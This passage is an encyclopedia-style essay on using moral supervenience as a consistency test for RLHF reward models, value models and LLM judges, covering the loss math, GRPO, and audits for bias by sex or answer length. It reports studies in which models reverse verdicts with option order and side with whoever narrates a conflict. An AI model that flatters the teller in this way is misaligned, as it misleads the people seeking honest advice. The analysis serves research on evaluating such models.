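# Moral Supervenience as a Consistency Test for Learned Reward and Value Models

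## What are moral supervenience and learned reward models?

Moral supervenience is the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one lie cannot be permissible and another impermissible unless something else differs between them, such as the liar's intentions. Philosophers discuss the principle mostly to find out what moral properties are.

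A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers train it on people's preferences between responses, then train the AI system to produce responses that score highly. The score is an evaluation, and supervenience seems to require that responses with different scores also differ in something that bears on how good they are. A reward model that gives the same medical advice a lower score when the patient is a woman seems to fail this requirement. Whether it does depends on which version of the principle is used and on what training determines about the model's scores.

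### The principle and its versions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* opens with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement matched this one in how much the manager took and how, the customers' trust in the manager, what became of the money, and every consequence, near or distant, it seems that it would also be wrong. For the second act to be right, something else about it would have to be different.

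The features that stay fixed in this thought experiment are base features, the ones on which a case's moral evaluation depends. Philosophers have found it hard to define them in general. Limiting them to natural features leaves out gods and spirits, whose actions would presumably matter morally if they existed. Counting all features makes the principle trivial, because a moral difference is already a difference. The principle also doesn't specify which base features matter. Väyrynen (2016) points out in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism* that a moral difference requires only some difference in base features, so rival moral theories can all accept the principle. It also holds in only one direction, so a theft and a betrayal can be equally wrong while having little else in common.

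The best-known argument for moral supervenience goes back to the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who brought the word "supervenience" into moral philosophy in 1952. Hare argued that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone exactly like him in all other respects must have been good as well. The same applies to acts. If someone told you that one act was right and another wrong, but that the two were exactly alike in every other respect, you would be puzzled and ask what the difference was. If they insisted that there was none, you might start to suspect that they were misusing the words "right" and "wrong". By contrast, if someone told you that cruelty is fine, you would be appalled, but you would know what they meant. On this argument, supervenience is part of what moral words mean.

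Some philosophers, including Matthew Kramer, doubt that last step. The principle may just be so obvious that confusion is the most charitable explanation for denying it, and people who deny it because of a worked-out argument do not seem confused about words. Henry Sidgwick offered a different kind of support for the principle in the nineteenth century. He thought that we have to accept brute accidents in physics, but that about right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". This makes the principle a demand for reasons, which still applies even if Hare was wrong about meaning.

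The principle comes in a weak and a strong form. Let $F$ be a moral property such as wrongness, let $G$ be a base feature (possibly a very complicated one), and read $\Box$ as "necessarily":

$$\text{Weak:}\quad \Box\,\forall F\,\forall x\,[Fx \rightarrow \exists G\,(Gx \wedge \forall y\,(Gy \rightarrow Fy))]$$

$$\text{Strong:}\quad \Box\,\forall F\,\forall x\,[Fx \rightarrow \exists G\,(Gx \wedge \Box\,\forall y\,(Gy \rightarrow Fy))]$$

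In words, whatever is wrong has some base feature such that everything with that feature is wrong too. The extra box in the strong form extends "everything" from one possible world to all of them. Take a lie that spares someone pain and leaves everybody happier. In a utilitarian world, where acts are right exactly when they maximise happiness, this lie and every lie just like it are right. In a Kantian world, where acts are right exactly when they satisfy the categorical imperative, all of those lies are wrong. Weak supervenience allows both worlds to be possible, since within each one, like cases have the same moral status. Strong supervenience does not, because it requires the same lie to have the same moral status in every world.

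Hare, and later Simon Blackburn, settled for something like the weak form, which *Non-factualism and evaluative supervenience* (2024) calls a mistake. They avoided the strong form because, if both boxes stand for truths of meaning, it implies that some base feature is tied to wrongness by definition, and few philosophers believe that. A common repair keeps the first box as a truth of meaning and reads the second as a claim about how things could be. The two worlds also show a limit of using supervenience as a test, since both are consistent and consistency alone cannot show which of them has the right ethics.

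So far the principle has been about properties, that is, whether wrongness itself can vary while the base features stay the same. In 1988 James Klagge argued that philosophers should separate this from a principle about judgements, which he called ascriptive supervenience. It holds that anyone who judges two cases differently while taking them to be alike in all base features makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four possible mistakes. One of the two judgements might be false, or one might lack justification. The judge might be misusing moral words, as Hare thought. Or judging in this way might itself be a moral fault.

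Only the version about judgements applies directly to a reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model gave different scores to two accounts of the bank manager's theft that matched in every base feature. The wrongness of the theft would not have varied, so the principle about properties would still hold, and the model would have scored at least one of the accounts badly. No model's output could count against a claim about wrongness itself. Ascriptive supervenience, by contrast, is a standard for evaluators. It also does not presuppose that there are moral facts, so people who disagree about them can still agree on the test.

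Klagge's principle fits reward models imperfectly, because it concerns cases that the judge *takes* to be alike, and it is unclear what it would mean for a reward model to take two inputs to be alike. In practice, the people running the test decide that two inputs match in all base features, then check whether the scores match too. A sceptic will object that any fixed scoring function passes trivially, because two inputs with different scores must differ at least in their text. Reward scores also cover helpfulness, accuracy and tone as well as morals, but this seems a less serious problem, since Väyrynen counts prudential and aesthetic values among the things that supervene, and a score for overall quality would fall under the same principle.

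### How preferences become a score

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Given a prompt $x$, this model writes two responses, and a human labeller picks the better one by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Labellers can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

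The developers then take a language model, often a copy of the one that wrote the responses, and add a small layer on top, the scalar head. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design, this layer turns the network's internal state at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) into a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. At first the number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

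$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Write $y_c$ for the response that the labeller chose and $y_r$ for the one that the labeller rejected. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of

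$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The quantity in brackets is the reward margin. With a margin of 0, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is about 0.69. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the chosen response, and the loss falls to 0.31. With a margin of −1, the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and the loss is 1.31. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most effect on training, and those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have very little.

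The labels don't record why a labeller preferred a response. A labeller may have picked one because it was accurate, but if accurate responses also tend to be longer, rewarding length lowers the loss too. The formula doesn't distinguish features that made a response better from features that happened to accompany them. It usually also leaves out how strong the preference was. Meta added a term for preference strength when training Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

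### What the loss leaves open

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, and this has an awkward consequence. Take any reward model $r$ and add to its scores an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The scores $r$ and $r'$ give the same margins, so they predict the same preferences and have the same loss. Developers therefore cannot distinguish $r$ from $r'$ using preference data, however many comparisons they collect. The preferences determine the scores only up to an additive constant, which may differ for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves this as a proposition and calls the problem "more than a technicality".

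This matters for a consistency test. If the medical advice scores 3.0 when the prompt describes a woman and 3.4 when it describes a man, the gap of 0.4 may only reflect a difference between the two prompts' constants, which the data never determined. Scoring a second, worse piece of advice under both prompts helps to check this. If it scores 1.0 for the woman and 1.4 for the man, the margin is 2.0 both times and the model has the same preferences in the two cases. If it scores 1.0 for both, the margins are 2.0 and 2.4, and no choice of constants can remove that difference. A test should therefore compare margins when the difference under test is in the prompt. When the difference is in the response, raw scores are enough, because both responses share a prompt and the constant cancels.

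A trained reward model outputs a definite number for every prompt, and developers sometimes shift the scores so that they average zero. This shift is a convention and adds no information about whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

### From score to behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the ranking within a prompt matters here, so the constant has no effect. Using a reward model to train the language model is more consequential. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, warn that a biased reward model may "poison the downstream model" during training.

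The model in training is the policy, $\pi$. Its developers look for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the language model they began with. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

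$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and the two factors cancel. Reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt therefore lead to the same best policy. Margins are another matter. Relative to the reference model, a margin of $m$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of only 0.2 makes it about seven times as likely as before, compared with its rival. Real training does not reach this ideal solution, but the direction is clear enough: a small and steady premium on some irrelevant feature can turn into a large change in behaviour.

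Developers long used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which standardises rewards within a prompt. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each response gets a training signal $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's constant. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so scores of 8, 5, 5 and 2 produce the same signals (1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41) as scores of 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.99. If four responses are equally good in every way that matters but their scores differ slightly because of the wording, GRPO produces training signals as large as it would for real differences in quality.

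### Other learned evaluators

Reward models are easy to confuse with value models, which estimate how much reward will follow from a given point. In PPO, a value model reads an unfinished response and predicts the score the finished one will get, and the algorithm rewards the policy for doing better than predicted. An ordinary reward model does this poorly. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models and tested them on pairs of responses. They agreed with the preference label 84% to 94% of the time on whole responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first halves alone, which is close to chance. With extra loss terms that pull the score at every token towards the final score, the largest model reached 89% on the first halves.

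Supervenience applies differently to value models, because their predictions depend on how the policy is likely to continue. Two half-finished answers may be equally good so far, but the policy may tend to finish one of them badly. If so, different values for the two are correct forecasts, not a sign of inconsistency. Nikulkov points out that a value model's output captures the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far.

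Developers also use ordinary language models as judges. The judge reads instructions, a prompt and usually two responses, then writes its verdict in words. One widely copied set of instructions, which Lambert reproduces, tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions bring a judge closer to Klagge's principle than a reward model can come, because they specify in advance which differences do not count. But a judge that samples its words at random can give two different verdicts on the same input, which a reward model with a fixed scalar head does not do.

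Finally, moral-judgement models are trained to give moral verdicts on described acts. For example, such a model might label "keeping a wallet found in the street" as "wrong". Supervenience applies to these outputs without further argument because they are expressed as moral judgements. But moral-judgement models are trained on different labels from reward models, so if one gives two cases the same verdict, that is no evidence that a reward model will score them alike.

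## Can a reward model violate supervenience at all?

If every fixed scoring function satisfies supervenience automatically, as the sceptic objects, then an audit has nothing to test. The objection has four steps:

1. A trained reward model with a scalar head is a function of its input. Its weights no longer change, so the same prompt and response always produce the same score.
2. Two inputs with different scores must therefore differ somewhere in their text.
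3. Differences in text are non-moral differences. Anyone can describe the length of an answer, its bullet points or the word "she" without using moral vocabulary.
4. Supervenience requires a moral difference to come with some other difference, and any other difference will do.

So no such model can violate the principle. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, at 0.01 points per word. Its scores are useless as evaluations, but two responses with different scores always differ in length, so the scores satisfy supervenience. The same is true of a model that gives a lower score to any response containing a woman's name.

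The objection is right about the bare principle, but it depends on counting every feature of the text as a base feature, which a tester doesn't have to do.

### One formula, three tests

Let $b(x,y)$ be a description of the base features of prompt $x$ and response $y$, in as much or as little detail as the tester chooses. Supervenience on $b$ then requires that, for all inputs,

$$\text{if } b(x,y) = b(x',y'), \text{ then } r(x,y) = r(x',y').$$

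Supervenience requires some function $g$ with $r(x,y) = g(b(x,y))$, where $b(x,y)$ is the description, so that someone who knew only the description could in principle work out the score. When the two prompts differ, the tester has to compare margins instead of raw scores, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant.

Whether a reward model can violate supervenience depends on the choice of $b$. If $b$ is the complete text, every function passes. If $b$ gives the same description of every input, only a model that gives everything the same score passes. Between these extremes, a less detailed $b$ makes the test harder. If a description $b_1$ can be worked out from a fuller description $b_2$, two inputs that match on $b_2$ also match on $b_1$. A model that passes with $b_1$ must therefore pass with $b_2$, but a model that passes with $b_2$ may still fail with $b_1$.

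The text test takes $b$ to be the exact text. A deterministic model can't fail it, except through tiny rounding differences on parallel hardware. A language model judge can fail it when run at a temperature such as 0.7, because the same input can then lead to different verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used that temperature for their evaluations in *Consistency Is Not Validity*.

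In the situation test, $b$ is the situation that the prompt describes, together with what the response reports or recommends. The word-counting model fails because the same advice can be given in 50 words or in 200. Some real judges also fail. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two sizes of Google's Gemma-4 model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. The smaller model changed its preference with the order in 35.1% of pairs where human raters were close to evenly split, and in 22.7% where the raters had a strong preference. For the larger model, the figures were 16.6% and 2.6%. The text test doesn't detect these reversals because the two inputs are different strings, even though they contain the same arguments. At a temperature of 0.7, some of the reversals may be sampling noise, and showing each pair twice in the *same* order would reveal how many.

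For the relevance test, $b$ contains only features that bear on how good the response is. The medical advice in the previous section needs this test because the patient's sex is part of the situation. A model can pass the situation test by treating every description of her case alike, even if it gives her a lower score than a man for no good reason.

The table applies the three tests to invented evaluators, on the assumption that the patient's sex is irrelevant to whether she needs a specialist and that the clarity of an explanation is relevant to its quality.

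| How the evaluator behaves | Text test | Situation test | Relevance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks its scores at random | fails | fails | fails |
| Adds 0.01 points for each word | passes | fails | fails |
| Deducts 0.4 from advice to see a specialist if the patient is a woman | passes | passes | fails |
| Scores a clear explanation above a muddled one with the same content | passes | fails | passes |
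| Gives every response the same score | passes | passes | passes |

The fourth row is a reason not to apply the situation test to every model. The test suits a model that gives moral verdicts on described acts, because the relevant features all belong to the situation and the verdict should not change with the wording. But a model that scores responses is supposed to evaluate wording as part of the response, so it can fail the test without being defective.

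### From some difference to a relevant difference

The relevance test is stricter than supervenience. Suppose Anna's rule is that everyone ought to do what she wants. Whether Anna wants something done is an ordinary psychological fact, so it can be a base feature. Two acts that match in all base features then match in whether Anna wants them, and her rule gives them the same verdict. If she also holds that the rule applies in every possible world, it satisfies strong as well as weak supervenience. Similarly, a company could train a reward model to favour any response that praises its products, and the scores would supervene on the text and the situation.

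Restricting the base excludes Anna's rule only while the rule refers to her by name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by Emad Atiq that ethical properties supervene on repeatable properties, those that more than one possible individual can have. Being tall is repeatable, unlike being Anna. Hare similarly kept proper names out of the base. But Anna's rule passes again if she replaces her name with a description that happens to fit nobody else, such as "the left-handed bassoonist at number 12", although she now has to accept that anyone else who fitted the description would have the same authority over her. The restriction achieves even less for reward models, because a name in the input is only a string of characters that any number of people could share, so it is already repeatable.

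Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, sets a higher standard. He holds that we cannot judge an act right for A and wrong for B unless we find some difference between them that we can regard as "a reasonable ground for difference in their duties". Being left-handed is a difference, but Anna would struggle to present it as a reasonable ground for obeying her. Sidgwick means this as practical advice against special pleading, which is granting oneself exceptions that one would deny to others. He thinks strong desire makes people too ready to believe that they ought to do what they want to do. If they ask whether any similar person in similar circumstances ought to do the same, the act often stops seeming right.

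A reward model has no interests of its own to favor, but models can favor whoever is speaking. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a small Gemma-4 model on ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from everyday requests for advice. It includes a measure of moral sycophancy, which means siding with the narrator of a conflict. The model's rate was 45.3%, and it sided with the narrator from both perspectives. It therefore treated the same conduct as right or wrong depending on who told the story, which is not a reasonable ground for a moral difference.

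Universalizability makes the commitment behind Sidgwick's advice explicit. Whoever gives a verdict on one case must accept the same verdict on every relevantly similar case, whichever people are in it. This goes beyond bare supervenience because judges must consider what they would say if the roles were reversed. It doesn't settle which similarities are relevant, and it doesn't make anyone impartial, since "everyone should pursue their own good" is a universal rule. According to *Sidgwick on Practical Reason* (2001), the egoist and the impartialist in Sidgwick's ethics both accept that what is right for me is right for everyone, but they disagree about what is good.

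Impartiality concerns whether it matters *who* gains or loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* treats impartiality in its broadest sense as a formal notion, and moral impartiality as a substantive and disputed one. The formal notion need not involve morality. In the entry's example, someone who picks an accountant on her friends' recommendations may be entirely impartial between the candidates.

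Neither consistency nor impartiality implies the other. An evaluator that assigns scores by rolling dice is inconsistent, even though it is impartial between men and women. The evaluator in the table that deducts 0.4 from advice for women is consistent but partial. An audit for demographic bias tests impartiality between groups, so supervenience alone does not support it. The audit also requires the claim that group membership is not a reasonable ground for the difference in score.

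Passing the consistency test does not prove that a model is right, either. Sidgwick says that Kant seems to have thought all particular duties could be deduced from a single test of this kind, and compares that view to thinking that formal logic supplies a complete criterion of truth. Conscientious people can sincerely want everyone to act on their principles and still disagree about what to do, so some of them must be wrong.

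The Gemma-4 experiments show the same gap. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, using its own comparisons of the arguments as the reward. If its preference between two arguments changed with their order, they counted the comparison as a tie. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios before training and 6.6% after. Its moral sycophancy hardly changed, at 44.0%, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Consistency across option orders was also easy to achieve without training. With four arbitrary worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model's verdict changed in only 4.3% of cases.

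### Can a reward model make this kind of mistake?

If a reward model has no beliefs about which cases are alike, it seems unable to violate Klagge's principle about judgements, however it scores the cases.

One reply is that a score can be mistaken without any belief behind it. If a kitchen scale shows two different weights for the same bag of flour, at least one reading is wrong, whatever one thinks about the inner life of scales. Write $v$ for the score that a response should get, and take two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt that match on $b$. If $v$ supervenes on $b$, then $v(y) = v(y')$, and it follows that

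$$|r(y) - r(y')| \;\le\; |r(y) - v(y)| + |r(y') - v(y')|.$$

The gap between the two scores is a lower bound on their combined error. If they differ by 0.4, at least one of them is wrong by 0.2 or more. The tester can know this without knowing $v$, but can't tell which score is wrong, and both may be off by much more than 0.2. The argument also doesn't require moral facts, because $v$ can be whatever standard the developers are prepared to defend, provided that it assigns the same value to inputs with the same $b$.

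This reply keeps only part of Klagge's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four kinds of mistake, of which inaccuracy carries over most easily to a device without beliefs. Misusing moral words, or judging in a morally objectionable way, seems to require somebody to do it.

A second reply is that the developers do have beliefs about which cases are alike. If they believe that two patients' cases match in every relevant respect, but train a policy on margins that differ between the two, they are treating the cases as different while believing they are alike. Klagge's principle then applies to the developers directly. I think this reply is better for questions of responsibility, and the inequality is better for measurement.

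The other objection is that most reward scores measure helpfulness, not morality. Väyrynen's wider list of things that supervene partly answers it. *Why Believe in Normative Supervenience?* (Roberts 2018) argues that anyone who accepts supervenience for morality, the beauty of paintings and the justification of beliefs should accept it for everything normative. Helpfulness fits this general claim, as long as $b$ includes facts about the reader. The same explanation of a tax rule may help an accountant and baffle a student, so it can receive different scores for the two without inconsistency.

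A harder version of the objection is that a reward model doesn't evaluate anything. It is trained to predict which response a labeller will choose. If labellers prefer longer answers, a higher score for the longer of two equally good answers is a correct prediction. Similarly, a value model's different forecasts for two equally good half-finished answers can both be correct.

This is true of prediction, and it means that a failed relevance test may reveal a fault in the labels rather than in the training procedure. But developers also use the scores to decide which responses a policy should learn to produce. For that purpose the scores have to track quality, and they can fail to do so even when the model predicts labellers' choices accurately.

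### Philosophers who doubt supervenience

A few philosophers reject moral supervenience or doubt the arguments for it. If they are right, the assumption that $v$ supervenes on $b$ might be false, and the inequality might not hold.

Alison Hills suggests that people may find it inconceivable for two otherwise identical acts to differ morally only because they are reluctant to imagine distasteful things, such as Hitler as a moral paragon. When less is at stake, as with a certain well-meant lie, most people can conceive of the act as permissible and can also conceive of it as impermissible. Anandi Hattiangadi similarly argues that utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are each conceivable, and that conceivability is generally a good guide to possibility. If each is true in some possible world otherwise like ours, supervenience fails.

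The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Hattiangadi with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of its atoms having 100 protons, or 110, but does not conclude that one plutonium atom could have 100 while another has 110. Similarly, someone can be unsure which moral theory is true without thinking that the answer could vary between otherwise identical worlds. The analogy seems to work against Hills's example of the lie too.

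Gideon Rosen accepts that the moral principles could have been different, but holds that they have their own kind of necessity, which he calls normative necessity. We keep the moral principles fixed when we consider how things would have been if some non-moral fact had been different. James Dreier objects that this leaves too much to luck. On Rosen's view, there may be a world just like ours in all relevant non-moral respects in which a parent's love for a child is evil, and it is hard to believe that parents here are merely lucky that their love is not.

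An audit can stay out of this dispute. It compares merely possible cases, since the patients in a counterfactual pair are usually invented, so a principle limited to actual people would be too weak. But the tester changes only a non-moral fact, such as the patient's sex, and asks what the right score would be then. Rosen's normative necessity covers this question. The tester assumes that the principles of morality are the same for both prompts, so Hattiangadi's worlds with rival moralities are not relevant, and neither is the lie that could be permissible in one world and impermissible in another. Hills's doubt about the evidence applies a little more broadly, because it also weakens the appeal to what we can conceive within a single world, but an audit can rely on Sidgwick's demand for reasons instead.

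Roberts's doubts are closer to the practical problem. One argument for supervenience is that we judge things good or bad because of their base features, so consistency requires us to judge things alike when they share those features. Roberts accepts that the same reasons call for the same judgement, but she denies that those reasons must always ultimately consist of base features. An act may be wrong because it is cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harms an innocent person. But "gratuitously" and "innocent" are also evaluative words, and it may be impossible to replace all such words with neutral description.

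A tester can accommodate this by allowing evaluative features into $b$, such as "considerate" or "clearly written", and the formula works the same way. But the tester then has no neutral procedure for deciding whether two inputs match, because people may disagree about which of two replies is more considerate. Roberts also discusses radical holism, the view that a feature which makes one act wrong may not count against another, or may even count in its favour. This view is compatible with supervenience, but it rules out a fixed list of irrelevant features. For example, a patient's sex may be irrelevant to advice about a sprained wrist but important to advice about a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy.

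### What the principle adds to invariance testing

Engineers already test models for invariance by changing an input in a way that should not matter and checking whether the output stays the same. A counterfactual audit does this too, and they can run one without knowing Hare's work. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an audit of reward models under the name of supervenience.

The closest work concerns language models' moral answers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, appeal to impartiality and universalizability as forms of moral consistency. They asked three fairly small models sets of three related questions, each time under one ethical theory, then translated the answers into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these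 contradictions may not violate supervenience, since the questions in a set also varied slightly in the moral tension they presented and may not have matched in every relevant feature. *SaGE* (2024) used paraphrases of moral questions, which are closer to a situation test, and found that consistency and task accuracy were independent problems.

*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a blog post by douwmarx, proposes measuring how much a reward model's score changes when someone edits a text according to a principle from a constitution, a written list of principles for an AI system. Its preliminary results suggest that reward models differ in which principles affect their scores. This measurement complements a test of supervenience because a model that gives every response the same score passes all three tests in the table. Only a check that the score responds to relevant features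 would detect this failure.

Supervenience mainly gives a reason to call a failed invariance test an error. The test by itself shows that an output is unstable, but not why that is bad. If the right score depends only on $b$, then when two inputs match on $b$ but get different scores, at least one score is wrong, and the inequality gives a minimum size for the error. The principle also widens the range of test cases to any two inputs that match on $b$, including two real conversations where neither is an edited version of the other.

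A developer can reply to a failed test by accepting that at least one score is wrong, or by naming a difference between the two inputs and defending it as a reasonable ground for scoring them differently. The second reply is a claim about $b$, and more measurements of $r$ will not settle it. Joseph Raz complained that supervenience explains very little, because it neither provides specific moral principles nor guarantees that we can find any. This complaint is fair for an audit, because the formula can't be applied until someone has chosen $b$, and supervenience doesn't help with that choice.

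## Who decides which differences are morally irrelevant?

Philosophers have tried to choose a fixed set of base features, but they face a dilemma that Nicholas Sturgeon described in 2009. The principle is trivial if the base includes every property, and somebody can reasonably reject it if the base includes fewer.

One proposal is that the base is everything non-moral, but morality might not supervene on that base. Some philosophers think that goodness is pleasantness, and some think that two situations could differ only in how much pleasantness they contain. If both views are right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the two situations would differ morally and in no other way. Frank Jackson proposed a base of whatever descriptive words, such as "round" or "badger", pick out, but a language may have too few words to express every difference that matters. Sturgeon himself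 accepts that morality supervenes on natural properties, but his only reasons are his reasons for thinking that moral properties are natural. He argues that people who reject that view can also reject the supervenience claim.

A tester faces the same choice. No fixed reward model can fail if the base includes the whole text, but leaving anything out means taking a position on what matters. This problem is less damaging for a tester than for a metaphysician. One reply to Sturgeon is that an argument from supervenience can still work against an opponent who accepts its base. If a company has a policy that a customer's race has no bearing on refunds, a tester can leave race out of the base and hold the company to its own policy, though the result won't persuade anyone who rejects that policy.

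### Why a fixed list fails

Holism about reasons is the view that a feature can count in one case and not in the next. It rules out any list of features that never matter, including one made up of sex, race, length and wording. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who defends this view, applies it to reasons of every kind, not only moral ones. He gives an example about ordinary belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, and is no longer even a weak reason to believe that it is red. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against the law.

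Holists have names for the features of a situation that affect whether a fact counts as a reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it. An appreciative audience is an enabler, which allows the humour to count as a reason. If the remark would also be offensive, that may be a defeater, which cancels the reason.

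Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that some reasons seem to count the same way in every case. For example, causing suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against an act. Generalists, who think moral thought depends on principles, add that the variation may itself follow rules. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

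These objections are of limited help to a tester. Crisp's example is a feature that always matters, so it doesn't help a tester find features that never do. A rule with conditions, such as "ignore the patient's sex unless it changes the medical risk", is compatible with holism, but someone still has to check the condition for every pair. Whichever side is right about principles, the tester has to label relevance case by case. Supervenience doesn't provide a rule for doing this either. It seems to guarantee that some true generalisation connects base features with verdicts, but philosophers on both sides agree that this could be an enormous list of alternatives, full of details that explain nothing.

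### A patient's sex

Suppose a 30-year-old patient asks how to take an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. One response explains the dose and warns against becoming pregnant, and another explains only the dose. A reward model scores the response with the warning 2.0 points higher if the patient is a woman and 0.2 points higher if the patient is a man. A test that treats sex as irrelevant would count the 1.8-point difference between these margins as a serious failure. But the margins should differ, because most women of that age need the warning and most men don't. If the patient is 70, sex is irrelevant because the warning is useless to both men and women.

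The same 30-year-old then asks for help with a CV for an accounting job. One response shortens the CV to two pages and another leaves it at six. The reward model scores the shorter version 2.0 points higher when the user is a man and 1.4 points higher when the user is a woman. It is hard to think of a reason a short CV would be more useful to a man, so the tester can assume the two margins should be equal. If so, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 or more.

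In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume that a fair model ignores group differences. They suggest this is partly because it is easy to change the social group in a prompt and check whether the output changes. Counterfactual audits for demographic bias use this method.

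They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. For example, a shop forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. Might it refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, or a hijab? US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice, so the right answer is the cap. Let $A$ be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, in which a model picks the right group. Let $W$ be the number, out of the other 1,000, in which it wrongly singles out a group. The two measures are

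$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}.$$

A model that always singled out a group, and picked the correct group whenever there was one, would score 1.0 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

Of the ten 2024 models that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o appeared fairest on older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95. On the new measures they rarely scored above 0.75. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences could raise difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. No single instruction specified when to treat groups differently. The study tested language models on multiple-choice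 questions, not reward models, but its lesson for an audit is fairly direct. If testers count every change of group as irrelevant, they will fail a reward model for correctly distinguishing between groups, as in the hijab example.

### The length of an answer

Length causes a different problem because it is often a clue to something that matters. Suppose a 60-word answer about a painkiller grows to 100 words. The extra 40 words might warn against combining the painkiller with another common medicine, or they might restate the question and wish the reader well. A reward model that adds 0.01 points per word raises the score by 0.4 in both cases, but only the warning justifies a higher score. Both longer answers have the same word count, so nobody can use it to tell whether the added text is morally relevant.

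Length can be partly informative. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it contains the warning and 0 if it doesn't, and that 60% of long answers contain it but only 10% of short ones. Long answers are then worth 0.6 on average and short ones 0.1, so someone who could see only the length would be right to bet on the longer answer.

Preference data can't always separate the clue from what it indicates. Suppose that in every comparison the chosen answer contains the warning and is also 40 words longer. One reward model gives 2 points for the warning, and another gives 0.05 points per word. Both score the chosen answer 2 points higher in every pair and have a loss of about 0.13, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preferences, so a spurious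 feature can look just like a relevant one.

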